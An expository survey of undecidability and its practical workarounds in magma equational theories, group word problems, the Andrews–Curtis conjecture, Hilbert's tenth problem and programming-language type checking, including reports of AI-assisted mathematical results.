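    Law 677:  x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))
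    Law 255:  x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x

A greedy construction had already given an infinite magma that satisfies law 677 but not law 255. For finite magmas, a complete proof search may not settle the question, because a statement can be true of all finite magmas without having a proof that the search can find. *Equational Theories*, the project's online account, proves that every finite linear magma satisfying law 677 also satisfies law 255, so any finite counterexample must be nonlinear.

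*FINITE* (Tao, 2024), the participants' discussion thread on this case, contains a useful reduction. Prover9 had proved the implication for magmas with cancellation on both sides, and Matthew Bolan and Tao worked out why:

1. In a finite magma, law 677 allows cancellation on the left. Suppose that some y satisfies y ◇ x = x.
2. Law 677 then becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x also equals y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x ◇ (x ◇ y) = x.
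3. Putting x for y in law 677 gives x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) = x. Comparing the two equations and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x.
4. Therefore ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = y ◇ x = x, which is law 255.

A counterexample thus had to contain an element x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x. The participants struggled to find enough magmas to search. One of them ran Vampire for 26 hours looking for a magma with eight elements that satisfies law 677. Mace4 with suitable settings can show in 1.5 seconds that none exists, but it too soon became too slow at larger sizes. Participants then built larger magmas by combining small ones. Provers also gave several false proofs of the implication because participants had made mistakes with "for all" when typing in the problem.

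On 7 December 2026, participants in the Equational Theories Project announced a finite magma that satisfies law 677 but not law 255. According to theHigherGeometer's *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026), they found it with the help of AI. The first example had 377 elements, and one with 197 followed within hours. A program that tried every table of every size would also have found a counterexample eventually, but the number of possible tables for 197 elements has about 89,000 digits.

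## How is the word problem for groups solved in practice?

A group is a magma whose operation is associative and which has an identity element, written 1, and an inverse for every element. Multiplying an element by its inverse gives 1. The moves of a Rubik's cube form a group, in which multiplying two moves means doing one after the other.

Algebraists often describe a group by a presentation, which consists of generators and relations. Every element is a product of generators and their inverses, and two products are equal only if the relations force them to be. For example, one presentation has generators a and b and relations a² = b² = (ab)³ = 1. A product written out in letters, such as babab, is a word. The word problem for a presentation is to decide whether a given word equals 1. This also covers deciding whether two words u and v are equal, since u = v exactly when uv⁻¹ = 1.

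The word problem is semi-decidable, because a program can list all the consequences of the relations until "this word equals 1" appears.

### A Turing machine inside a group

Pyotr Novikov proved in 1955 that some group with finitely many generators and relations has an undecidable word problem. William Boone published a different proof in 1958. The idea is to make equations between words imitate the steps of a Turing machine:

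1. A word records the machine's tape, with a letter for its internal state inserted just before the symbol it is reading.
2. Each instruction becomes an equation. Suppose that in state q the machine reads c, writes d, moves right and enters state r. The equation is qc = dr, and replacing qc with dr carries out the step.
3. Further equations erase the tape after the machine halts, so every halting run ends in the same word h.

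The starting word then equals h exactly when the machine halts. This remains true even though the equations can also be used backwards, because the machine has at most one possible next step at any point.

Emil Post and Andrey Markov had proved this much in 1947 for structures without inverses. In a group, inverses allow cancellation, so uw = vw implies u = v, and this can make two words equal even when no run of the machine connects them. Boone added generators and relations to prevent this. Two of the new generators are t and k. For a starting word W, the word W⁻¹tW commutes with k exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for the word problem could check whether they commute, and would therefore decide halting. In 1986 Donald Collins gave an example with only 10 generators and 27 relations.

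### Knuth–Bendix completion

Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a method in 1970 that turns equations into rules for simplifying words. Each rule replaces a word with a shorter one, or with one of the same length that comes earlier in the alphabet. The presentation above gives the rules aa → 1, bb → 1 and ababab → 1. The program then looks for words that two rules simplify differently:

1. In aababab, removing aa leaves babab, but removing ababab leaves a. The program adds the rule babab → a.
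2. In bbabab, removing bb leaves abab, but the new rule gives ba. The program adds abab → ba.
3. In aabab, removing aa leaves bab, but the latest rule gives aba. The program adds bab → aba.

The last rule makes the longer ones unnecessary, which leaves three: aa → 1, bb → 1 and bab → aba. Every word now simplifies to a single final result, called its normal form, so completion stops. Two words are equal exactly when they have the same normal form. For example, babab becomes abaab, then abb and then a. A normal form cannot contain aa, bb or bab, so the group has only six elements: 1, a, b, ab, ba and aba. They correspond to the six ways to rearrange three cards, with a swapping the first two cards and b swapping the last two.

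Completion may also produce new rules forever, even when the word problem is easy. Suppose the only equation is bab = aba and there are no inverses. Both sides have three letters, so a word can equal only words of its own length, and a program could list them all. But completion adds baaba → abaab, then baaaba → abaabb, and so on. This happens because of the choice of letters. If we introduce a new letter c for ab, completion stops with four rules: ab → c, ca → bc, bcb → cc and ccb → acc. The Swift compiler, which uses completion to compare types, runs the same risk of never finishing.

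### Coset enumeration

J. A. Todd and H. S. M. Coxeter devised another method in 1936, for hand calculation. It starts with a subgroup H, a smaller group inside the group. Multiplying all elements of H by one element of the group gives a coset, and the cosets divide the group into blocks of equal size. The number of cosets is the index of H. The method works out how each generator moves the cosets. In the example, let H be the subgroup generated by a:

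1. Call H itself coset 1. Since a belongs to H, multiplying by a leaves coset 1 where it is.
2. Multiplying coset 1 by b gives a coset that we call 2. Since b² = 1, b also sends 2 back to 1.
3. Multiplying coset 2 by a gives coset 3, and a sends 3 back to 2.
4. Since (ab)³ = 1, following the letters a, b, a, b, a, b from coset 1 must lead back to 1. The first three letters lead to 3. Working backwards from the end, the last two letters must start from 3 as well. So the fourth letter, b, sends 3 to 3.

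The table is now complete, with three cosets. H contains only 1 and a, so the group has six elements, as before. In larger examples, the program may find that two cosets it numbered separately are the same, and then it merges them.

If the program eventually applies every relation to every coset, it stops exactly when H has finite index. If H contains only 1, each coset is a single element, so the program stops exactly when the group is finite. However, no algorithm can calculate in advance how long this could take. If one could, we could decide whether a presentation describes the trivial group, which has only one element, by running coset enumeration for that long and checking whether it had stopped with one coset. Sergei Adian and Michael Rabin proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide this. In practice, an enumeration may define millions of cosets before they all collapse into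 one.

### Dehn's algorithm and hyperbolic groups

A simpler method works for many infinite groups. Max Dehn introduced it in 1912 for groups that describe loops on surfaces. One such group has generators a, b, c and d and the single relation abABcdCD = 1, where capital letters stand for inverses. A word that a presentation sets equal to 1, such as abABcdCD, is called a relator.

Dehn's algorithm searches the given word for more than half of a relator and replaces it with the inverse of the rest. Here it can replace abABc with dcD. It can start reading the relator at any letter, wrapping around at the end, and can also read it backwards with each letter inverted. It also cancels pairs such as aA. Each of these steps shortens the word, so the algorithm always stops. Dehn proved that, for this group, it reaches the empty word whenever the original word equals 1. The word abAB contains only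 half of the relator, so the algorithm cannot shorten it. Therefore abAB is not 1, and a and b do not commute.

In 1987 Mikhail Gromov defined hyperbolic groups by a geometric condition. They are exactly the groups that have a finite presentation on which Dehn's algorithm always gives the right answer. The group with generators a and b and the relation ab = ba isn't hyperbolic. If A and B are the inverses of a and b, the word aabbAABB equals 1 in this group, but Dehn's algorithm leaves it unchanged because it doesn't contain three consecutive letters of the relator abAB. The word problem for this group is still easy, since a word equals 1 exactly when each letter occurs as often as its inverse.

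### Automatic groups and the last Fibonacci group

Automatic groups include all hyperbolic groups and this commutative group. A program can solve their word problem with finite automata, machines that read words letter by letter with a fixed amount of memory. One automaton recognises normal forms. For each generator, another reads two normal forms side by side and checks whether the second equals the first multiplied by that generator. To simplify a word, the program starts from the normal form of 1 and multiplies by one letter at a time, finding the new normal form after each. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the word's length.

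Automata helped settle whether one of the Fibonacci groups, F(2, 9), is finite. The group F(2, n) has n generators arranged in a circle, and the product of any two neighbours, in order, is the next generator. In 1965 John Conway posed the problem of showing that F(2, 5) has 11 elements. Coset enumeration later showed that F(2, 7) has 29. By 1979 mathematicians knew whether each of these groups was finite, except for F(2, 9). George Havas, J. S. Richardson and Leon Sterling showed by computer that F(2, 9) has at least 152 × 5^741 elements, a number with 521 digits. This suggested that the group was infinite but did not prove it, and no coset enumeration could list that many elements.

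M. F. Newman proved in 1990 that F(2, 9) is infinite. In 1995 Derek Holt gave a second proof with programs that compute automata. Such programs run completion for a while, even if it would never finish, and guess the automata from the rules found so far. They then check separately that the automata fit the group's relations. For F(2, 9), the automaton for normal forms showed directly that the powers of a generator never repeat. Holt's automata also solve the group's word problem, which Newman's proof did not do.

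### Which groups have a solvable word problem?

| Family | How to solve the word problem | How to confirm that a group belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | List the elements by coset enumeration | Coset enumeration stops |
| One relator | Reduce to shorter relators (Wilhelm Magnus, 1932) | Count the relators |
| Hyperbolic | Dehn's algorithm | A search eventually confirms it |
| Automatic | Finite automata | A search eventually finds and checks the automata |

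No algorithm can decide whether a given presentation describes a finite, hyperbolic or automatic group. A user therefore often has to run several programs and wait to see whether one succeeds.

For residually finite groups, two searches can run side by side, like the provers and model finders of the previous section. One looks for a proof that the word equals 1, and the other looks for a finite group that satisfies all the relations but in which the word does not equal 1. Such a finite group exists for every word that does not equal 1 in the original group, so one of the two searches always succeeds.

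The word problem is usually easy for random presentations. Suppose a presentation has two generators and two random relators of 100 letters each. Dehn's algorithm always works if the relators have no common stretch as long as a sixth of their length, here 17 letters. The probability that two random stretches of 17 letters agree is about 1 in 170 million. There are about 20,000 ways to line up the two relators, including reading one of them backwards, so the chance that they share such a stretch is about 1 in 8,600. Including repetitions within a single relator doubles the risk to about 1 in 4,300.

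The probability that a random group with a fixed number of relators is hyperbolic approaches 1 as the relators grow longer. If the number of relators grows fast enough with their length, the group almost certainly has only one or two elements, and its word problem is also easy. Boone's presentations are far from random because their relations must together simulate a machine. The presentations that mathematicians choose to study aren't random either, and some very short ones remain unresolved after decades of work.

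### The Andrews–Curtis conjecture

For some of these short presentations, the group itself is known and the open question is how to simplify the presentation. In 1965 James Andrews and Morton Curtis considered balanced presentations, which have as many relators as generators. They conjectured that three moves can turn any balanced presentation of the trivial group into the one whose relators are just the generators:

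- Replace a relator with its inverse.
- Multiply one relator by another.
- Replace a relator r with wrw⁻¹, where w is any word.

If the relations are x = y² and xyx = yxy, the moves allow us to replace x with y² in the second, which gives y⁵ = y⁴ and hence y = 1. The first relation then gives x = 1.

Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby proposed a series of possible counterexamples in 1985. The shortest one still open, AK(3), has the relations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy. It takes only a few lines to prove that its group is trivial:

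1. The second relation can be written (xy)x = y(xy), so (xy)x³ = y³(xy).
2. Since x³ equals y⁴, it commutes with both x and y. Therefore (xy)x³ = x³(xy).
3. Comparing the two gives y³ = x³ = y⁴, so y = 1. The second relation then becomes x² = x, so x = 1.

This proof does not give a sequence of Andrews–Curtis moves, because it keeps reusing the original relations as it derives new ones. The moves allow only two relators at any time, and each move overwrites one of them.

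Given enough time, a program could find any sequence of moves that exists by trying them all, but in practice the sequence may be too long. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak proved that some presentations need a number of moves that grows faster than exponentially with their length, as Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Two-Hump Problem*. Greedy search, a common shortcut, always continues from the shortest presentation found so far, but it works poorly when the relators have to grow much longer before they can shrink.

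Shehper and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, trained a program by trial and error to choose the moves. They tested it on 1,190 presentations from a family proposed by Charles Miller and Paul Schupp. It did better than trying all short sequences of moves in order, and it solved some presentations that were hard for greedy search, but it did not consistently outperform greedy search. Gukov (2025), in *AI and AC*, reports that the wider project also shortened all but two of the Akbulut–Kirby presentations and settled three infinite subfamilies of the Miller–Schupp family.

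Shehper and colleagues also settled a weaker question about AK(3), whether it simplifies when a fourth move is allowed. The stable version of the conjecture allows this move, which adds a new generator z together with the relator z, or removes such a pair. By computer search, they connected AK(3) to a presentation already known to simplify with this move. *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited* (2025) gives a second proof, found with Prover9. Theorem provers can also find sequences of ordinary moves. *Automated theorem proving reveals a lengthy Andrews–Curtis trivialization* (2025) presents one for a Miller–Schupp candidate with the relation a⁻¹b⁹a = b¹⁰, though other methods had settled the case by the time the article appeared.

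### The candidates that remain

Much of the progress since then has come from a better choice of moves. Fagan and colleagues combined many small moves into one substitution, which inserts one relator into the other at a place where letters cancel. With substitutions, greedy search examined at most 614 presentations to solve any case that had previously taken up to a million. It solved 640 of the 1,190 benchmark presentations, over 100 of them for the first time.

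More computing time helped very little. Greedy search solved 604 of the 640 after examining at most 10,000 presentations for each. Raising the limit to a million solved the other 36, and raising it to ten million solved no more. Many of the 550 unsolved presentations can be turned into one another by Andrews–Curtis moves, so Fagan and colleagues sorted them into 261 classes. Solving one member of a class would solve the rest.

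The shortest cases depend largely on AK(3), whose relators have 13 letters in total. Every two-generator presentation of the trivial group with at most 12 letters satisfies the conjecture, and every one with 13 either satisfies it or can be turned into AK(3). Shehper and colleagues found six hard Miller–Schupp presentations with 14 letters and stated that four of them could be turned into AK(3), but did not publish the moves.

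In *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier*, Carreras (2026) worked with AI systems to find some of the missing sequences. Two of the six presentations can be turned into AK(3), one in 66 moves and the other in 13. The other four form two pairs, and Carreras found sequences that connect the members of each pair. One pair includes the presentation x⁻¹y²x = y³, y⁻¹x²y = x³, which dates from 1980 or earlier. Each sequence is a witness that a small program can check in under a second.

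Carreras also searched for a path of substitutions from one presentation in each pair to AK(3). The search examined 13.5 million presentations and ruled out every such path on which the total length stays at or below 26 letters. One of the two presentations already connected to AK(3) needed only a path that never exceeds 19 letters. Paths for the remaining pairs may pass through longer presentations or need other moves, so the search is not evidence that no path exists.

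AK(3) was still open in July 2026. *Andrews-Curtis groups* (2025) notes that many people believe the conjecture is false. If AK(3) is a counterexample, a search for moves will run forever, and a proof will need a property that the moves preserve and distinguishes AK(3) from the trivial presentation. Nobody has found such a property. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide which balanced presentations describe the trivial group either, so it isn't clear that undecidability contributes to the difficulty.

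The conjecture is also linked to topology, because each possible counterexample describes a four-dimensional shape that might be an exotic sphere, which matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. In December 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal AI model, that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), every way of building the new spheres needs pieces called 3-handles. Shapes that come from balanced presentations can be built without 3-handles, so the new spheres cannot be among them, and the Andrews–Curtis conjecture remains open.

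## Which Diophantine equations can be solved?

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers (positive, negative or zero). For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4, while x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1900 David Hilbert presented a list of problems, and the tenth was to find a procedure that determines whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

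The problem is semi-decidable, because a program can try all combinations of values in order of size. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide every case, building on work published in 1961 by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

### Turning programs into equations

The four mathematicians proved that every semi-decidable set of natural numbers is Diophantine, which is much more than Hilbert's question required. A set is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P such that a number a belongs to the set exactly when P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution. For example, the composite numbers are Diophantine because a is composite exactly when a = (x + 2)(y + 2) for some natural numbers x and y. The converse of the theorem also holds, because an algorithm can confirm every member of a Diophantine set by searching for a solution.

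Suppose we number all programs. The numbers of the programs that halt form a semi-decidable set, so there is one polynomial P such that P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution exactly when program number a halts. An algorithm for Hilbert's problem would therefore decide the halting problem.

The main obstacle in the proof was exponential growth. The equations that Davis, Putnam and Robinson used to describe a computation had unknowns in the exponents, as in 2^x. Matiyasevich showed how to replace these with polynomial equations, using properties of the Fibonacci numbers. This is possible because a short polynomial equation can describe a sequence that grows exponentially. For example, the natural numbers x for which 5x² + 4 is a square are 0, 1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on, which is every second Fibonacci number. From 1 onwards, each is more than two and a half times the one before.

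One odd consequence of the theorem, given by Sun (2026) in *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns*, is that there is a polynomial in nine variables whose non-negative values, when the variables are natural numbers, are exactly the primes. The construction uses a trick of Putnam's. Suppose P = 0 has a solution exactly when x is prime. The expression (x + 1)(1 − P²) − 1 equals x if P is 0 and is negative otherwise.

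### Which classes are decidable?

Equations with one unknown are decidable because their coefficients limit how large a solution can be. The absolute value of any nonzero solution is at most the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients after the first. For x³ − 4x − 15 = 0 this limit is 19, so a program only needs to try the integers from −19 to 19, and it finds x = 3.

Restricting the degree to 4 doesn't make the problem decidable, because new unknowns can replace high powers. Take the equation x⁵ = y² + 7. If u = x² and v = u², it becomes vx = y² + 7. A sum of squares is 0 only if every square is 0, so all three conditions fit into one equation of degree 4:

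    (u − x²)² + (v − u²)² + (vx − y² − 7)² = 0

The table combines Sun's results on the number of unknowns with the results on degree summarized in *On the shortest open cubic equations* (Grechuk and Ratcliffe, 2026).

| Equations | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| One unknown | Yes |
| Degree 1 or 2, any number of unknowns | Yes |
| Degree 3, two unknowns | Yes |
| Degree 3, three or more unknowns | Open |
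| Degree 4, any number of unknowns | No |
| Nine unknowns, any degree | No |

Sun reduced the last figure from 11 to 9 in September 2026. The general cases from two to eight unknowns remain open.

The equations behind these results are enormous. Sun's bound on the degree of an equation with nine unknowns that can imitate any program has 39 digits. With degree 4, the construction needs 47 unknowns. Number theorists usually study far smaller equations, and the theorem doesn't show that any of those is impossible to settle.

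### Proving that there is no solution

The simplest proofs that an equation has no integer solution compare remainders. The equation 2xyz + 1 = 0 has none because the left side is always odd. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 has none because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so a sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5.

Remainders alone are not always enough. Whatever whole number m we choose, there are x and y for which y² and x³ + 7 leave the same remainder on division by m. Yet y² = x³ + 7 has no solution, as Victor-Amédée Lebesgue proved in 1869:

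1. Suppose there is a solution. If x were even, x³ would be a multiple of 8, so y² would leave remainder 7 on division by 8. Squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so x is odd.
2. Adding 1 to both sides gives y² + 1 = x³ + 8 = (x + 2)((x − 1)² + 3).
3. Since x is odd, (x − 1)² is a multiple of 4, so (x − 1)² + 3 leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It is positive and odd, so it is a product of odd primes. If all of them left remainder 1 on division by 4, their product would too. At least one prime factor p therefore leaves remainder 3.
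4. This p divides y² + 1, so y² and −1 leave the same remainder on division by p. Raising both to the power (p − 1)/2, which is odd, shows that y^(p−1) and −1 leave the same remainder.
5. By Fermat's little theorem, y^(p−1) leaves remainder 1, since p cannot divide y. So 1 and −1 leave the same remainder, which means that p divides 2. But p is odd, so there is no solution.

Steps 4 and 5 show that no prime with remainder 3 on division by 4 divides a number of the form z² + 1. This fact also implies that x²y + y² + z² + 1 = 0 has no integer solutions. Substituting a = −y gives a(x² − a) = z² + 1. The factors a and x² − a must both be positive, because their product is positive and their sum, x², is not negative. Every positive divisor of z² + 1 leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 4, and the two factors cannot both be even, because z² + 1 is never a multiple of 4. Their sum x² therefore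 leaves remainder 2 or 3, which is impossible for a square.

Harder equations need deeper facts of this kind. Grechuk and Ratcliffe proved that 7x³ + 2y³ = 3z² + 1 has no solution by working with numbers of the form a + bω, where ω is a complex number whose cube is 1. The right side splits into two factors in these numbers. They then used the law of cubic reciprocity, which describes when a number is a cube modulo a prime, to show that the right side has a prime factor p for which 28 is not a cube modulo p. But p also divides 7x³ + 2y³, and multiplying by 4 shows that 28x³ and (−2y)³ leave the same remainder when divided by p. This would make 28 a cube modulo p unless p divides both x and y. They excluded that case by counting how many times p divides each side.

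### Descent, Baker's bounds and curves

Fermat's method of descent resembles a termination proof. Suppose x³ + 2y³ + 4z³ = 0 has an integer solution other than x = y = z = 0. Then x must be even, and writing x = 2a and dividing by 2 gives 4a³ + y³ + 2z³ = 0. Now y must be even, and repeating the step shows that z must be even too. Halving all three numbers therefore gives another solution of the original equation. Repeating this would produce integers of ever smaller size without end, which is impossible.

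Another approach is to prove that any solution must lie below some limit. In 1968 Alan Baker did this for y² = x³ + k, where k is any whole number except 0. A program can try every value up to Baker's limit, so this class is decidable. But for k = 7 the limit is e raised to a power that has about 108,000 digits. Number theorists use lattice reduction to lower such limits, often far enough for a computer to finish the search.

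An equation in two unknowns describes a curve. Points on the curve whose coordinates are integers or fractions are called rational points, and they include the equation's integer solutions. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through (3, 5). The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more tangents in the same way gives infinitely many rational points. Only (3, 5) and (3, −5) have integer coordinates. Curves on which lines produce new points in this way are called elliptic curves.

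Carl Ludwig Siegel proved in 1929 that all but the simplest curves have only finitely many integer points. His proof gives no limit on the size of those points, so a search that has found ten cannot rule out an eleventh. For many individual curves, other methods can show that the list of known points is complete.

### The cost of a "yes"

Showing that an equation has a solution can take a lot of computation, as in the search for three cubes that add up to a given number k. Roger Heath-Brown conjectured that there are infinitely many solutions unless k leaves remainder 4 or 5 when divided by 9. By 2016 a search had covered all k below 1,000 with cubes of numbers up to 10^15, but several values, including 33, still had no known solution.

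Booker (2019), in *Cracking the problem with 33*, used a method that is faster for a single k:

1. Let d = x + y. Since x³ + y³ is a multiple of x + y, d must divide k − z³.
2. For each d, the program computes which values of z satisfy this condition. For most d there are few of them in the range of the search.
3. For each pair d and z, it checks whether 3d(4(k − z³) − d³) is a square. If it is, the root is 3d times the difference between x and y, which gives both numbers.

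For k = 29, the program could try d = 4 and z = 1. The expression is 576 = 24², so x and y differ by 24/12 = 2. This gives x = 3 and y = 1, and 27 + 1 + 1 = 29. According to the survey *Power values of power sums* (2023), a search up to a limit B takes slightly more than B steps. Trying all pairs of numbers would take about B².

Booker's search found a solution for 33, and later in 2019 Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one for 42:

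    33 = 8866128975287528³ − 8778405442862239³ − 2736111468807040³
    42 = 80435758145817515³ + 12602123297335631³ − 80538738812075974³

Finding three integer cubes that sum to 42 took over a million hours of computing time on volunteers' home computers, though anyone can check the solution in a fraction of a second. Choudhry (2023) notes in *Expressing three consecutive integers as sums of three cubes* that solutions are now known for every number up to 100 that remainders don't rule out. The smallest unresolved number is 114.

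If Heath-Brown's conjecture is true, we can decide whether k is a sum of three cubes by dividing k by 9 and checking the remainder. Finding the cubes could still take far longer than anyone can wait, but undecidability wouldn't be the cause.

### Solving equations in order of size

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, has been working through all Diophantine equations from the smallest up. The project began with a 2018 question on the forum MathOverflow about which unsolved equation is the smallest. To measure an equation's size, Grechuk moves all terms to one side, makes every coefficient positive, replaces every variable with 2 and adds up the result. For y² = x³ + 7, the size is 4 + 8 + 7 = 19. Only finitely many equations have any given size, if equations that differ only in the names of their variables count as the same.

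In 2021 the smallest equation whose solvability was open had size 31, according to *Diophantine equations* (2021). Grechuk keeps a public list of open cases, *A systematic approach to Diophantine equations* (Grechuk, 2024). In the version of 30 October 2026, the smallest are three equations of size 34:

    x³ − y² + y²z² + 6 = 0
    x³ + xy + y² + y²z² + 2 = 0
    x³ + xy²z + z² + 6 = 0

The list also covers other questions, such as whether an equation has infinitely many solutions. It began with 205 equations that Grechuk's 2024 book had left open:

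| Date | Solved | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 0 | 205 |
| January 2026 | 21 | 184 |
| July 2026 | 69 | 136 |
| 1 October 2026 | 124 | 81 |
| 30 October 2026 | 145 | 60 |

A few of the cases counted as solved were already in the literature, or were counted because Grechuk decided that a known description of their solutions was good enough. But people working with AI models settled most of the cases closed after July 2026.

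Some of the equations turned out to have large solutions. In April 2026 Grechuk and Ratcliffe listed the five shortest open cubic equations, using a related measure of size. Avi Eisenberg, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, found solutions to three of them. For y²z + yz² = x³ + x² + 3x − 1, the solution consists of three 14-digit numbers:

    x = 16852584801875
    y = 20167801990609
    z = −28496089784237

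Solutions can be much larger still. Grechuk and Ratcliffe explain that for some equations, the number of solutions up to a limit B probably grows only in proportion to the logarithm of B, so even the smallest solution may be huge. Grechuk found a solution to y² + 7xyz + 3x³ − 2 = 0 in which z has 44 digits, far too many for a direct search to find it.

One way to reach such numbers is to look for a formula. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found one for y² + x²y + z²x + 2 = 0:

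    x = −2a²,  y = 2(a − 1)a⁴ + 2b,  z = 2ba³ + 1

This gives a solution whenever a² − 2b² = 1. For example, a = 3 and b = 2 give x = −18, y = 328 and z = 109. Replacing a with 3a + 4b and b with 2a + 3b gives another pair, here 17 and 12, and repeating this produces arbitrarily large solutions. Checking the formula takes routine algebra.

Other cases needed a proof that no solution exists. One was y³ + xy = x⁴ + 4, which had been among the smallest open equations in two unknowns since 2021. Eugene Go used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro to prove that this equation and 29 similar ones have no solutions. Grechuk and Go published the proofs in *Certifying non-existence of integer points on curves* (2026).

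The same programme shows how quickly the models have improved. The challenge in Epoch AI's *Finiteness Problem for Diophantine Equations* is to show that each of nine equations has infinitely many solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro failed on the full problem and on an easier warm-up, but by March 2026 ChatGPT 5.4 Pro had solved three of the nine. The other six were still open in October, the smallest being z² + y²z + x³ − 2 = 0.

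Some equations remain unsolved. One is x³ + x + y³ + y + z³ + z = xyz + 1, which has been the smallest open symmetric equation since 2021. Nobody knows whether it has a very large solution or none.

### Other number systems

Hilbert's question also makes sense if the unknowns can take values outside the whole numbers, such as all numbers a + b√2 with whole a and b. The equation x² = 2 has a solution in this larger system but not in the whole numbers, so an algorithm for the larger system would not directly answer questions about whole numbers. It could still be used to answer them if some polynomial equation singled out the whole numbers within the larger system, because one could then require every unknown to satisfy that equation.

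The numbers a + b√2 are an example of a ring of integers. Every number field, made by adding a root of a polynomial, such as √2, to the rational numbers, has one. Earlier researchers had shown that the necessary equations could come from elliptic curves that have infinitely many points over a smaller field and gain no independent new ones over a larger field. Koymans and Pagano (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, found enough such curves to prove undecidability for every ring of integers. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave another proof in 2025.

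Koymans and Pagano's theorem covers every infinite ring built from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The rational numbers are not such a ring, because any finite list of fractions has only finitely many primes dividing its denominators, and these operations never introduce a new one. The theorem therefore leaves the rational case open.

An internal OpenAI model proved that no algorithm can decide whether a Diophantine equation has a solution in rational numbers, and OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026. In *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (2026), Sun points out that the proof gave no limit on the number of unknowns and no single equation that picks out the whole numbers among the rationals. Sun showed that 38 unknowns are enough for undecidability, and two preprints in November supplied such an equation.

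Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, explain the idea with a simpler proof that assumes three unproved conjectures:

1. They choose an elliptic curve with a point P. Drawing lines through known points gives its multiples 2P, 3P and so on, and the point nP represents the whole number n.
2. They write down polynomial conditions that connect a rational number t with a point nP. Every whole number t satisfies them with n = t.
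3. If t = A/B is not a whole number, the conditions force many primes to divide A − nB. Comparing sizes then shows that the number of digits in the coordinates of nP is at most proportional to the logarithm of n, apart from a constant. But this number really grows like n², so n must be small, and only finitely many fractions t can satisfy the conditions.
4. A last condition excludes those fractions one by one, which leaves exactly the whole numbers.

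Thanases Pheidas proposed the main strategy in 2000. OpenAI's proof avoids the three conjectures by proving weaker results that suffice. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (Sun, 2026) extends undecidability to the fields obtained by adding √2, √3 or √6 to the rational numbers, and Sun conjectures that it holds for every number field.

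## Why do undecidable type systems still compile?

Like polynomial equations, the types in some programming languages can encode any computation. A type describes a kind of value, such as "integer" or "list of integers", and compilers check types to catch mistakes like adding a number to a list. This check is undecidable in C++, Java, Haskell, Rust, TypeScript and Swift, yet programmers routinely compile code in these languages.

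Type checking is a search for a proof. Suppose a program prints a list of lists of integers, and the language has two rules:

- Integers are printable.
- If values of type T are printable, so are lists of T.

To prove that a list of lists of integers is printable, the compiler applies the second rule twice and then the first. It repeats searches like this on every build. The search in this example must end because each step leads to a shorter type. Other rules can lead to longer types, and then the search may go on forever.

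### Running a program inside the compiler

A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code for particular types or numbers. These two templates count the steps of the Collatz loop:

    template<int N> struct Steps {
        static const int value =
            1 + Steps<(N % 2 == 0) ? N / 2 : 3 * N + 1>::value;
    };
    template<> struct Steps<1> { static const int value = 0; };

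The second template covers N = 1, and the first covers every other N. If a program uses `Steps<3>::value`, the compiler needs the value for 10, which in turn depends on the values for 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It then works backwards and gets 7. The program can use this number as the length of an array, so the compiler must finish the computation before it can check the rest of the code.

C++ integers have a fixed size, but nested types such as `Next<Next<Zero>>` can represent numbers of any size. Templates can use these types to simulate any Turing machine. Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation* describes this ability as an accident, since the designers only wanted code that works for many types. *Template Metaprogramming* credits the first demonstration to Erwin Unruh, who showed the C++ committee a program that made the compiler print prime numbers in its error messages.

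### Subtyping

A type A is a subtype of B if a program can use an A wherever it needs a B. For example, Integer is a subtype of Number in Java. Some languages also allow functions that work "for every type T that is a subtype of Number", which is called bounded quantification.

Theorists study bounded quantification in F<:, a small language. Giorgio Ghelli had published a proof that the standard subtyping algorithm for F<: always stops, but the proof was wrong, and the algorithm runs forever on some inputs. In 1991 Benjamin Pierce announced, "much to my surprise", that no algorithm can decide subtyping in F<:. His proof, published in 1994, translates each two-counter machine into a subtyping question whose answer is "yes" exactly when the machine halts. Language designers can avoid the problem by comparing two functions with bounded type parameters only if their bounds are the same.

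A two-line Java program shows how a subtype question can go round in circles:

    interface N<T> {}
    interface C extends N<N<? super C>> {}

Here `? super C` stands for any supertype of C. C is declared as an `N<T>`, where T is `N<? super C>`. To decide whether C is a subtype of `N<? super C>`, a compiler must therefore check whether C is a subtype of T, which is the same question. A compiler could detect this repetition, but with slightly different declarations the types keep growing and the question never repeats.

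*Java Generics are Turing Complete* (Grigore, 2016) shows how to simulate any Turing machine with generic class declarations. The class names on the two sides of a subtype question serve as the tape, and the declarations as the instructions. One type is a subtype of the other exactly when the machine halts.

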